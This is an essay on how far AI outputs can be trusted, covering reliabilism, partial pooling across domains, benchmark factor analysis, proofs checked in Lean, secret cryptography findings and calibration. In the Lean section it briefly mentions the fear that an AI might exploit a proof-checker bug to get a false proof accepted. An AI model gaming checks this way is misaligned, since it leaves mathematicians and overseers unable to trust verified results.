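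We trust experts because we think they have good reasons for what they say. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but this works only because somebody has a proof that others can examine. Duede argues that even if a model has reasons, we can't examine them. Researchers can estimate which parts of an input affected the output, but this means inferring the reasons from how the model would respond to other inputs, which we don't have to do with a mathematician. Duede still thinks trust in deep learning can be justified, but in a new way, by experimenting on the models.

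His argument about experts applies better to a network that only labels images than to current language models, which can argue for their answers in writing. A user who can judge the argument has what Goldman calls direct justification, and a computer can check some proofs for her. But this doesn't make the model an expert in Duede's sense. Marchal and colleagues warn that the reasoning a model displays may be a plausible explanation for an answer it would have given anyway. A good written argument is therefore a reason to believe its conclusion, but a weaker reason to trust the model's next answer.

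Duede also seems to ask too much of track records. He says that scientists can't rely on test results alone because they can't rule out having underestimated the risk of failure. But they can't rule that out with a new drug either, and a large trial still justifies prescribing it to patients like those in the trial. His examples do show that a test record supports trust only in cases similar to those tested, and that it is unusually hard to know which cases are similar when the model is opaque.

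### Reliable for which task?

Computational reliabilism is a more optimistic view of the same problem. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed it for computer simulations, and Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning. On this view, we are justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it produces true outputs most of the time. We need signs of its reliability, such as its technical performance, the scientific practices behind its design and use, and the scrutiny of a research community, but we don't need to see how it works inside. We trust microscopes on similar grounds, because they follow the laws of optics, trained people use them, and other scientists can question what those people report.

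Durán uses a 2016 study to explain why performance alone is not enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and it reached an AUC of .954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it hadn't simply memorised the photos. Durán still denies that anyone could be justified in believing that a person is a criminal because of the network's output. Finding out which facial features the network used wouldn't help either, because that would explain the output without giving us a reason to believe it.

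This AUC is slightly higher than the tumour network's at the second hospital, so if the tumour network is more believable, that must be because of what else we know about its subject. Pathologists know that cancer changes the appearance of tissue, and laboratory tests can confirm what they see. We have no comparable reason to think that criminals' faces look different. The label is also doubtful, since "criminal" here meant that someone was wanted or had a conviction, which depends on the police and courts as well as on what the person did. Norton's theory of induction implies that a test score that would be convincing in one subject may be very weak evidence in another.

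Computational reliabilism also has to specify what is reliable. This is the generality problem, which affects every view that bases justification on reliable processes. The source of the bookkeeper's answer about the painkiller could be described as her assistant, her assistant answering medical questions, or her assistant answering a question about two particular drugs late at night. The rate of true answers may differ for each description. The choice of description makes little difference for an algorithm that does one job, but for a general assistant it is the choice among source-level trust, domain-level trust, and something narrower. The definition of a reliable algorithm doesn't settle which description to use.

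In *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) define reliability narrowly, for a human-AI team doing a particular task with a fixed AI system and fixed rules for using it. An example is a doctor who consults an AI about skin lesions. One sign that such a team is reliable is that it has done better in the past than either the doctor or the AI alone. They warn that this sign is weak by itself, because a poor doctor and a poor AI can do better together than alone and still perform poorly. They also want reports to include whether performance remains stable after the system is updated.

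Even a single task can be too broad a category for judging an AI's reliability. Ferrario and colleagues point out that good overall results can hide failures in particular groups of cases. If a system gets 2% of 900 common lesions wrong but 30% of 100 rare ones, its overall error rate is only 4.8%. A patient with a rare lesion should use the 30% figure, if anyone has measured it.

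## How far accuracy in one subject predicts accuracy in another

There is often little or no data on the error rate that matters to a user. The user then has to decide how much to rely on the system's record in other subjects. The standard statistical method for this is partial pooling, which combines a system's record in one subject with its record in others. The weight given to the other subjects depends on how much accuracy varies between subjects, which researchers can measure.

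### Partial pooling

Suppose an AI system is right 90% of the time on average across many domains. In a new domain, someone checks 20 of its answers and finds 14 correct, or 70%. Because the sample is small, the system's true accuracy in that domain could easily be higher, and its record elsewhere is some reason to think it is.

The usual calculation treats the record elsewhere as a number of extra answers, n, of which 90% are correct. (The technical name is a Beta prior worth n observations.) It adds them to the 20 real ones:

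estimate = (0.9 × n + 14) ÷ (n + 20)

If domains differ widely, n might be 10, and the estimate is 23 ÷ 30, or 77%. If they are very similar, n might be 200, and the estimate is 194 ÷ 220, or 88%.

| How much domains differ | Value of n | Estimate after 14 of 20 correct | Estimate after 140 of 200 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other domains are no guide | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| Widely | 10 | 77% | 71% |
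| Slightly | 200 | 88% | 80% |
| Not at all | unlimited | 90% | 90% |

The first row gives each domain its own verdict, and the last gives every domain the same one. Strictly separate domain-level trust and source-level trust are therefore the two extremes of a single calculation. The choice of n matters less as people mark more answers, unless they have decided in advance that all domains are the same.

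One can work out n from the domains already tested. If their accuracies have an average of m and a standard deviation of s (roughly, the typical distance from the average), then

n = m × (1 − m) ÷ s² − 1

With an average of 90%, a standard deviation of 9 points gives an n of about 10, and one of 2 points gives about 200. The new results can also be a reason to doubt the chosen n. A system that was right 90% of the time in the new domain would get 14 or fewer out of 20 right only about once in 90 tries, so someone who started with n = 200 should ask whether the domains are as similar as they thought.

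Before anyone has marked an answer in the new domain, the estimate is 90% whatever n is. But accuracy is below 80% in about 13% of domains if n is 10, and in practically none if n is 200. The bookkeeper is in this position when she asks about her painkiller. She has checked her assistant only on arithmetic and code, and she can learn very little from two domains about how much its accuracy varies between domains.

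The number of domains a test covers matters more than one might expect. Developers and researchers usually test models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions. One of the best known, MMLU, covers many academic and professional subjects, and researchers commonly calculate its margin of error as if every question were an independent trial. Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, call this assumption implausible because questions from related subjects draw on overlapping knowledge. Suppose that n is 10 and someone tests a system on 100 questions in each of ten domains. If the 1,000 answers were independent, the standard error of the average would be about 1 point. When the average is used to estimate accuracy across all domains of this kind, its standard error is about 3 points, because the test covers only ten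 of them.

Lin and colleagues also prove that this extra uncertainty disappears when only estimating the full benchmark score from a random subset of its questions. Results on a few hundred questions can therefore predict results on the rest of a benchmark well but give little information about accuracy in a subject the benchmark leaves out.

### Are stronger models stronger everywhere?

A century ago, psychologists noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They explained this with a general factor, a single quantity that raises or lowers all of a person's scores. Factor analysis estimates how much of the variation in scores such a factor would account for. Several groups have now applied it to AI models' scores on benchmarks.

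*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) describes two early studies with different results. One found three factors, and the largest explained 33% of the variation the tests shared. In the other, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor that explained 65.6% of all the variation in scores.

More recent studies mostly agree with Ilić and Gignac. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a public leaderboard from July 2026. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took scores from the same organisation. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, ran their own tests with more than 109,000 questions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure but covers by far the fewest models.

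| Study | Models | Tests | Variation explained by the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 75% |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 163 | almost 70% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable. Zhu's, for example, is a share of the variation that the tests have in common, and Zhu counts the same model at two effort settings as two models. But all the percentages suggest that a model that beats another on one benchmark will usually beat it on the rest.

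Part of the pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. Zhu finds that release date accounts for about half of the variation in the general factor. Adjusting every score for release date reduced the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, although with so few models the true drop could be anything from zero to about 33 points. Someone choosing between two models released in the same month may therefore find that each has its own strengths. Some tests also don't fit the pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, scores on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, had almost no correlation (.04) with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. This may be a fluke, since some of the correlations in that study rest on as few as five models.

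A stricter test is to predict scores left out of the analysis. Zhu removed one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks that imitate paid work or multi-step tasks, a simple average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the differences between models. Using three factors raised this to 81%, but only with the best-fitting statistical methods. With other methods, three factors predicted worse than the average. A single number therefore captures most of the information this leaderboard gives about which model is better.

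Krumdick and colleagues needed even less information. They gave a model 16 carefully chosen questions and used its answers to predict its accuracy on 112 tasks it hadn't attempted, in subjects from medicine to programming, with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. The method also relied on the results of 55 other models on all of those tasks. It used the 16 answers to place the new model among the others, and the others' results to estimate how hard each task was. Those results wouldn't exist for a subject in which nobody had tested any model, so the study supports source-level trust less strongly than it may seem to.

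Krumdick and colleagues also tried a simpler estimate using the partial-pooling formula. It combines a model's results on a task with other models' average on that task, rather than with the model's own record elsewhere. The average counts as five extra answers, so if other models averaged 80% and the new one got 14 out of 20, the estimate would be (4 + 14) ÷ 25, or 72%. The bookkeeper could use this approach too. If she knew how well similar assistants answered questions about drug interactions, that might be a better guide to her own assistant's accuracy on them than its arithmetic.

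### Is one model equally reliable everywhere?

A general factor is not evidence that a model is equally reliable in every subject, as the following invented scores show.

| | Arithmetic | Contract law | Rare diseases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Model B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| Model C | 85% | 60% | 20% |

Model A is the best in every subject and Model C the worst, so a single factor explains all of the variation between them. Yet each model is far less reliable about rare diseases than about arithmetic. Conversely, if many models all scored between 88% and 92% in every subject, in no consistent order, there would be no general factor, but a user could rely on any of them about equally in each subject.

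Factor analysis can't detect the gap between arithmetic and rare diseases, because it starts by rescaling the scores. Zhu, for instance, sets the average score on every benchmark to zero, which removes any difference in how hard the benchmarks are. This makes sense for comparing models, but the bookkeeper wants to compare one assistant's answers on two subjects, so she needs the differences that the rescaling removes.

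Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, give the unscaled accuracy of one model, GPT-4o, on 20 benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024 and current models do much better, but the results show how large the differences within one model can be. These are some of them:

| Benchmark | What it is meant to test | GPT-4o's accuracy |
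|---|---|---|
| Date Arithmetic | Calculating with dates | 98.9% |
| SAT | Questions from a US college entrance exam | 98.3% |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculations | 88.0% |
| SciBench | Scientific problem-solving | 83.7% |
| LSAT | Questions from a law school entrance exam | 81.6% |
| Data Analysis | Analysing data | 69.7% |
| Math | Mathematics | 59.0% |
| OmniMath | Olympiad mathematics | 34.4% |
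| ChemLLMBench | Naming, describing and designing molecules | 27.2% |

GPT-4o's scores across all 20 benchmarks average about 74%, with a standard deviation of about 22 points. With these figures, the formula for n gives roughly 3. If a new benchmark came from the same mixture, GPT-4o's record on the other 20 would therefore count for no more than three marked answers on the new one. Someone who had marked 20 answers on the new benchmark could almost ignore the record elsewhere.

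Accuracy seems to carry over much better between languages. *DEPART* (2026) attributes two-thirds of the variation in scores on multilingual tests of language understanding to some models being better than others overall. Particular combinations of model and language scored about 5 points above or below what was expected, for reasons the study could not identify. If a model's accuracy averaged 80% and varied between languages only in this way, n would be about 60. A good record in Spanish would then be useful evidence about accuracy in Portuguese, though 60 marked answers in Portuguese would be just as useful.

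However, subject doesn't explain all the differences between GPT-4o's scores. Math and OmniMath both test mathematics, but OmniMath is harder. Zhou and colleagues give a clearer example, a small reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but 61.8% on the easy half of a benchmark of Olympiad problems and 13.3% on the hard half. A single accuracy figure for Olympiad mathematics would have described neither half. Elliott's proposal to group cases by type of difficulty would suit these results better than grouping them by school subject.

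In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, a study of more recent models, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) try to separate difficulty from ability. They compare benchmark scores to a high jumper's record. Knowing that she cleared 85% of her attempts is of little use unless we know how high the bar was. If we know that she can clear two metres, we can predict how she will do at any height.

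Prunty and colleagues collected about 19,500 questions from 22 sources. They had two AI models rate, on scales from 0 to 5, how heavily each question relies on abilities such as language, planning, and keeping track of objects. They combined these abilities into eight broader ones and ran six systems from Google and OpenAI, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the questions. They then used the right and wrong answers to estimate the level of demand each system could handle for each ability.

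The systems' overall averages ranged from about 2.6 to 3.7, but scores differed much more between abilities. The average across systems was 5.6 for factual knowledge, 2.0 for planning and 0.3 for keeping track of objects. All six systems had similar strengths and weaknesses, so switching to another system would not have avoided the weak areas. Progress was also uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning and the next system scored 2.37, while the systems differed relatively little in knowledge and language.

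The exact size of these gaps is uncertain because the raters defined level 3 separately for each ability, and Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 3 in planning is as hard as level 3 in language. The gap is smaller in the raw results, where the systems correctly answered 65% of the questions that involved social understanding and 46% of those that involved keeping track of objects. But each question requires several abilities at once, which blurs the differences between them. Neither measure suggests that the systems are equally reliable across abilities.

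Models with higher general scores usually do better on most benchmarks, so a general score is useful for choosing a model. But each model's accuracy varies so much between kinds of task that its average is a poor guide to any one of them. A company that buys the top model on a leaderboard has probably bought the best one for both its lawyers and its accountants, but it still doesn't know whether that model is good enough for legal work.

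### Predicting success on a single question

An accurate score for a narrow subject still doesn't show which answers are wrong. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) measures how often a model answers the same question correctly when it is worded in different ways. Two models could both be right 80% of the time, but the first always answers the same 80% of questions correctly, however they are worded, and always gets the rest wrong. The second answers every question correctly in 80% of its wordings. Asking again in different words would help a user of the second model, since most of its answers to a question will agree on the right one. It wouldn't help a user of the first, who needs to know which questions that model gets wrong.

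Zhou and colleagues try to predict this from the question alone. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands: 11 for general abilities such as logical reasoning, five for areas of knowledge, and two for features such as how unusual the question is. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from the 20 benchmarks on every scale. On a sample of the questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five people. A nineteenth rating recorded how hard it would be to guess the answer, since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

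They ran 15 models on all the questions. For each model, they trained a simple statistical program to predict from the ratings whether the model's answer to a question would be correct. The program made each prediction without seeing the answer, so a user could in principle run it before asking the question.

Zhou and colleagues scored these predictions by AUC, the measure that Pizzochero and Ratti used for their tumour network. Here, correctly answered questions take the place of images that contain a tumour. The average AUC across models was .84 on questions from familiar tasks, .81 when whole tasks were kept out of the training data, and .75 when whole benchmarks were kept out. Predicting from a model's average accuracy alone would score .5, the same as guessing, because every question would get the same predicted chance of success.

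Two rival methods worked directly from the wording of the questions. One, a language model given extra training for the purpose, matched the demand ratings on familiar tasks, but it fell to .79 on new tasks and did much worse than the ratings on new benchmarks. This suggests that the model had partly learned what questions in particular benchmarks look like, whereas the ratings captured something about why questions are hard.

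The drop to .75 matters because the bookkeeper's question doesn't come from a benchmark. In their 2025 preprint under the same title, Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop partly to gaps in the data. Some benchmarks, such as the one on chemistry, combine demands in ways that no other benchmark does, so the program's training data included nothing similar. They expect predictions to improve with a wider range of questions. They also report that the drop was largest for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that even the hardest questions were often too easy for the best of these. Current models are much stronger, so the program would need harder questions to learn where they fail.

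A score of .75 means that the program ranks a right answer above a wrong one three times out of four. That could help a company decide which answers a person should check first. It is much less useful for someone deciding whether to take a tablet, since the program will often rank a wrong answer above a right one.

This approach falls between domain-level and claim-level trust. It gives each question its own probability, but bases it on the model's pooled results on questions with similar demands. Two questions about drug interactions could have the same ratings on every scale even though the model answers only one of them correctly.

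### The race for high-rank elliptic curves

Results can be uneven even within one small area of mathematics. An elliptic curve is an equation of the form y² = x³ + ax + b. Number theorists want to know which solutions have both x and y as fractions. Some curves have infinitely many of these solutions, and a curve's rank is the number of independent starting points needed to generate them all. Most curves have rank 0 or 1, and high ranks are extremely rare.

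In November 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, described the race to find curves of high rank. Noam Elkies, a mathematician at Harvard, found a curve of rank at least 28 in 2006, and he and Zev Klagsbrun reached 29 in 2024. In August 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the engineer Ava Howell announced curves of rank 30 and then 31. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* reports that Anthropic's model Claude needed only days to break the record. Since then, people using AI have found thousands more curves with ranks of at least 30 or 31. They have searched roughly 10 billion billion curves and found three with a rank of at least 32.

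Mathematicians would also like to know whether ranks have an upper limit, but the race for record ranks hasn't brought them closer to an answer. All the new curves come from a technique Elkies invented in 2006, slicing a particular surface in the right way. Samuel Li, an amateur number theorist, has found several other surfaces that work, but the method can produce only one record at a time. Blair Butler, one of the mathematicians who found a curve of rank 32, told Quanta Magazine that settling the question would seem to need a new idea. His collaborator Lewis Combes saw no hint that anyone, human or computer, had one.

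In work on elliptic curves, AI beat the human record in one search within days but had made no visible progress on a theoretical question by November. A single score combining these results would be misleading about both, and it would be an even worse guide to the rest of mathematics, where AI has also helped with other kinds of problems. In *Mathematicians use AI to find mysterious symmetries, solving decades-old problem*, Chiou reports one such success from the same autumn.

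The race shows what AI can discover, not how often its statements are true. A system that could not settle the question of an upper limit could still be completely reliable about it if it admitted this. Nobody has to trust an AI's record to believe in the new curves, because a computer can confirm that the listed solutions fit the equation and are independent of one another. A user would face a harder decision if a system whose curves had all been genuine gave a confident argument about the upper limit that could not be checked.

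### Whether unchecked subjects resemble checked ones

Partial pooling assumes what statisticians call exchangeability. Roughly, this means that before seeing any results, we have no reason to expect the system to do better in one domain than in another, and renumbering the domains wouldn't change our expectations. Lin and colleagues' benchmark results depend on a version of this assumption, as do the estimates of 77% and 88%. The formula handles domains that differ unpredictably, but not a new domain that differs systematically from the others.

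Unchecked subjects often differ systematically from checked ones. The bookkeeper has checked arithmetic and code because they are easy to check, and she hasn't checked medicine because she can't. If her assistant is also better at subjects that are easy to check, her record will overstate its accuracy in subjects she hasn't checked. Checking more sums would make her surer of its accuracy in arithmetic, but it would not reveal this bias.

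Benchmarks have the same limitation, because somebody has to mark the answers. Krumdick and colleagues acknowledge that their questions are mostly short tasks with clear correct answers, and that long conversations or plans with many steps may require abilities these questions don't measure. In the set that Prunty and colleagues assembled, no question reached the highest level of demand on any of the eight abilities, and few reached the second highest. The spread of accuracy between benchmarks therefore measures how much accuracy varies among questions that people can mark, most of them fairly easy, and accuracy may vary more among other questions.

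A user who judges this year's AI assistant by last year's may also make the opposite error and trust it too little. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines whether AI judges can tell which of two models is more capable by comparing their written work on benchmarks that no longer challenge them. The judges' predictions held up well for more capable models of the same general type. But judges from before the arrival of reasoning models underestimated the new ones, because the link between how a model's work looked and what it could do had changed.

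If we know that a system does worse on rare topics or long problems, one remedy is to pool a new question only with others of similar length and topic rarity, as Zhou and colleagues do with their 18 scales. Exchangeability then only has to hold among questions with the same ratings, which is easier to believe, though it still fails if the new subject differs in a way the scales leave out.

The other remedy is to mark some answers in the new domain. Pizzochero and Ratti, for example, had to test their tumour network on the second hospital's images to find out whether it worked there. The bookkeeper could ask her pharmacist to mark 20 of her assistant's answers about drug interactions. If the assistant averaged 90% elsewhere, with n at 10, the estimate for drug interactions would rise to 93% if 19 were right and fall to 77% if only 14 were. The 20 answers would count for twice as much as everything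 she had checked before. The questions would still have to resemble the one she asks at midnight. If the pharmacist marked only answers about common tablets, the bookkeeper would learn little about the assistant's accuracy on an unusual one.

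## Evidence that attaches to a single AI claim

In September 2026 Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to factor a 270-digit number into two 135-digit numbers. *RSA-896* (Weis 2026) prints the number and both factors in full. Anyone can multiply the factors and get the original number, so readers can accept the result without knowing how often Claude is right or whether Weis is honest. Few AI claims come with evidence this good. A rough test of how much trust a claim still requires is whether its evidence would be just as convincing coming from a known liar.

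### Factors that anyone can multiply

RSA, a common encryption method, relies on the fact that computers can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly but take extremely long to recover them from the product. RSA-896, an 896-digit binary number, is one of a set published years ago as factoring challenges. Eisele (2026) explains in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics chips (GPUs). The search took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, the work one chip would do in 30 years. A computer can check the answer in far less than a second, and a reader can do part of the check by hand. The factors end in 919 and 489, whose product, 449,391, ends in the same three digits as RSA-896.

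The multiplication proves only that the factors are correct. It is not evidence of how much of the work Claude did, for example. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, mentions that a slightly smaller challenge number had been factored about two weeks earlier. The man who factored it described his method as "good old pencil and paper". Hall questions this account in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*. The factors can't show whether it is true, because they would be the same whatever method he had used.

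A bank also can't learn from the factors of one number whether its own keys are safe. RSA keys now usually have at least 2,048 binary digits, and Ivezic thinks ordinary computers still can't factor numbers that long. To accept that, the bank has to trust people who understand factoring methods.

### What a proof checker adds

Many mathematical results can't be confirmed by a calculation like this. In October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle is to find out whether any setting of a group of on-off switches meets every condition on a long list. Each condition involves three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 20 is on". Anyone can quickly check a proposed setting, as with the factors of RSA-896. But n switches have 2ⁿ possible settings, so trying them all soon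 becomes impractical as n grows.

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It says that for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that Claude found the core of a faster algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

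OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n × log log n ÷ √log n) steps, leaving out a constant in the exponent. The fraction log log n ÷ √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every positive c, and ETH is false. But the fraction shrinks very slowly: with logarithms to base 2, it is 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and still 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits. No computer could hold a puzzle with that many switches, so the refutation has to be confirmed by a proof, not by running the algorithm on examples.

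Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean as well as in ordinary mathematical prose. A prose proof leaves out steps that expert readers can fill in. A Lean proof spells out every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why, so a proof from a liar would be as good as any other, provided the kernel works and the theorem in the file is the one people care about.

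The kernel is less of a worry than it might seem. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a short run of bugs that people found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, partly because AI models had become very good at finding them. Lean's developers recommend running a proof through several separately written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Perrin's measurements of Avogadro's number supported one another for the same reason. Breitner also wrote a formally verified checker, which mathematicians used in November on the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people fear that an AI might exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted, but Breitner has not seen one try unless somebody asked it to.

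Checking that the file states the right theorem is harder, because Lean can't do it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example in which a short piece of code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The code's statement is that for all natural numbers a, b and c, and every n of at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false, though Lean still accepts it as a statement.

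That slip would do no harm, since nobody could prove the false version. A slip that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous. If the code had mistakenly stated the theorem for exponent 0, the proof would be trivial, because any number to the power 0 is 1 in Lean and 1 + 1 is not 1. Lean would accept that proof, and a careless reader might think it had verified Fermat's Last Theorem.

Some theorems have statements that take a lot of work just to read. The AI company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of a large part of algebra. According to Xena, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem. The proof supports the definitions because the theorem says that every finite simple group is on the list. If one entry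 had been defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing and the theorem would be false. The proof offers less protection against a definition that is too broad.

The phrase "checked in Lean" can therefore mislead when applied to a whole collection of results. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, many with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said otherwise. To find out what Lean has verified for a given theorem, a reader has to open its file, so this is a retail question in Magnus and Callender's sense.

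For ETH, Fortnow notes that OpenAI's Lean proof gives a slower algorithm than its paper does. The slower algorithm is still fast enough to refute ETH, so the difference matters for finding the best running time but not for deciding whether ETH is false. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), AI models compared Anthropic's Lean proof with the printed version, and a volunteer, Totó Busnello, later read both companies' formal statements by hand. Busnello didn't compare them with the papers, but a person who can see that the formal statement contradicts ETH doesn't need the paper.

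People can also accept the refutation without relying on Lean. Within two days of OpenAI's announcement, the computer scientists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs that aimed at simplicity instead of speed, and a month later Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Simplifying an argument is hard without understanding it, so these proofs are also evidence that competent people had followed the main idea. Fortnow hadn't checked any proof himself when he wrote that "it is safe to assume now that the exponential-time hypothesis is toast".

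Mathematicians relied on one another in this way long before AI. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls giving up on fully understanding the original proofs of some central theorems in his field and trusting the authors and other readers instead. A reader who accepts a Lean proof after reading its statement takes less on trust than Fortnow did with those theorems.

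### When the evidence is secret

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand quantum computers. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders can't verify the claim by multiplying factors or checking a proof.

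Outsiders have to rely on testimony. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that three US agencies said on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, adds that Whitehouse's agency had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. The companies told the US government, which told Britain, so the three reports are not independent. The agencies' statements are much stronger evidence if their own cryptographers checked the mathematics than if they only passed on what they had heard. Whitehouse's use of the word "valid" suggests that somebody in government had checked.

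The companies' and agencies' actions are probably better evidence than their statements. Both companies had planned to spend several years moving their own systems to the new standards, and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately. Organizations are unlikely to take such expensive steps over a discovery that wasn't real.

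But these actions don't show how serious the weaknesses are. Kobie (2026), in *Confused by warnings?*, sees a conflict between the NSA's urgency and the government's assurance that there is no immediate threat. The two could be consistent, since a spy can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later. Outsiders can't tell whether they are, because that depends on details the companies are keeping secret.

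Companies have a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the evidence might mean publishing the attack. In some cases a company could prove that it has an attack without describing it. Weis's factors would have been just as convincing if he had never mentioned his software. But this works only for attacks that somebody can carry out. If a weakness cuts the computation an attack needs by a factor of a thousand, but the attack still needs far too much to be carried out, the company has nothing to demonstrate.

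Anthropic had published other cryptographic results on 30 November, about the lattice mathematics that several of the new standards use. It had shared them with outside cryptographers two weeks earlier. The cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that Anthropic's new attack on the standards needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. They expected others to improve the attack, and recommended that organisations continue moving to the new standards. Ryan also found in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) that the results don't break lattice-based cryptography.

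The two announcements came from the same company in the same week and covered the same subject, so someone who judges claims by source or by domain would trust them equally. Yet an engineer can find out what the lattice results mean for a particular standard but not whether the other weaknesses affect her system.

### What it means to be 80% sure

Most AI answers come with no proof, but a model can output a confidence level with each one. A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of its answers at 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, and a system that is calibrated over a large group may not be calibrated over parts of it.

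Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant gives 1,000 answers at 80% confidence, half about tax and half about drug interactions. It gets 800 right, so it looks calibrated overall, but 95% of the tax answers are right (475 of 500) and only 65% of the drug answers are (325 of 500). Someone who acted on all the drug answers would expect 100 mistakes and make 175. Someone who asked only about tax would waste time double-checking answers that were nearly always right.

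A real model can be too cautious on one set of questions and far too confident on another. In *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave twelve models nearly 2,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o got 74% right, but its average confidence was 63%. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of very hard questions that Long Phan and colleagues released the same year, GPT-4o got only about 3% right. Every model they tested had a calibration error of more than 70 percentage points, mostly because the models gave wrong answers with high confidence.

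The second result arises partly because Phan and colleagues kept only questions that leading models, including GPT-4o, had failed to answer. Even a perfectly calibrated model gets some questions wrong, and it will look overconfident if it is tested again on only those questions. The exam is therefore poor evidence about calibration in everyday use, but a user with unusually hard questions can't assume that a model's ordinary calibration applies to them.

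Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that confidence will help tell right answers from wrong ones. A system that is right 80% of the time and always says "80%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to check. Similarly, in medicine, Omar and colleagues found that GPT-4o's confidence was only about 5 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, and no other model they tested had a larger gap.

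### Calibration in many groups at once

In 2018 the computer scientists Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Michael Kim, Omer Reingold and Guy Rothblum proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, because predictions can be calibrated for a whole population but not for a minority within it. For every group on a chosen list, and at every level of confidence, the share of correct answers must be close to the stated confidence. The groups may overlap, so a question about a rare disease, asked in Spanish, might count towards the figures for medicine, for rare topics and for Spanish.

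The list matters because a system can pass for broad groups and fail for narrower ones. In this invented example, every answer has a stated confidence of 80%, and each of the four combinations of subject and topic has the same number of answers.

| Share of answers that are right | Common topics | Rare topics | All topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Law | 70% | 90% | 80% |
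| Both subjects | 80% | 80% | 80% |

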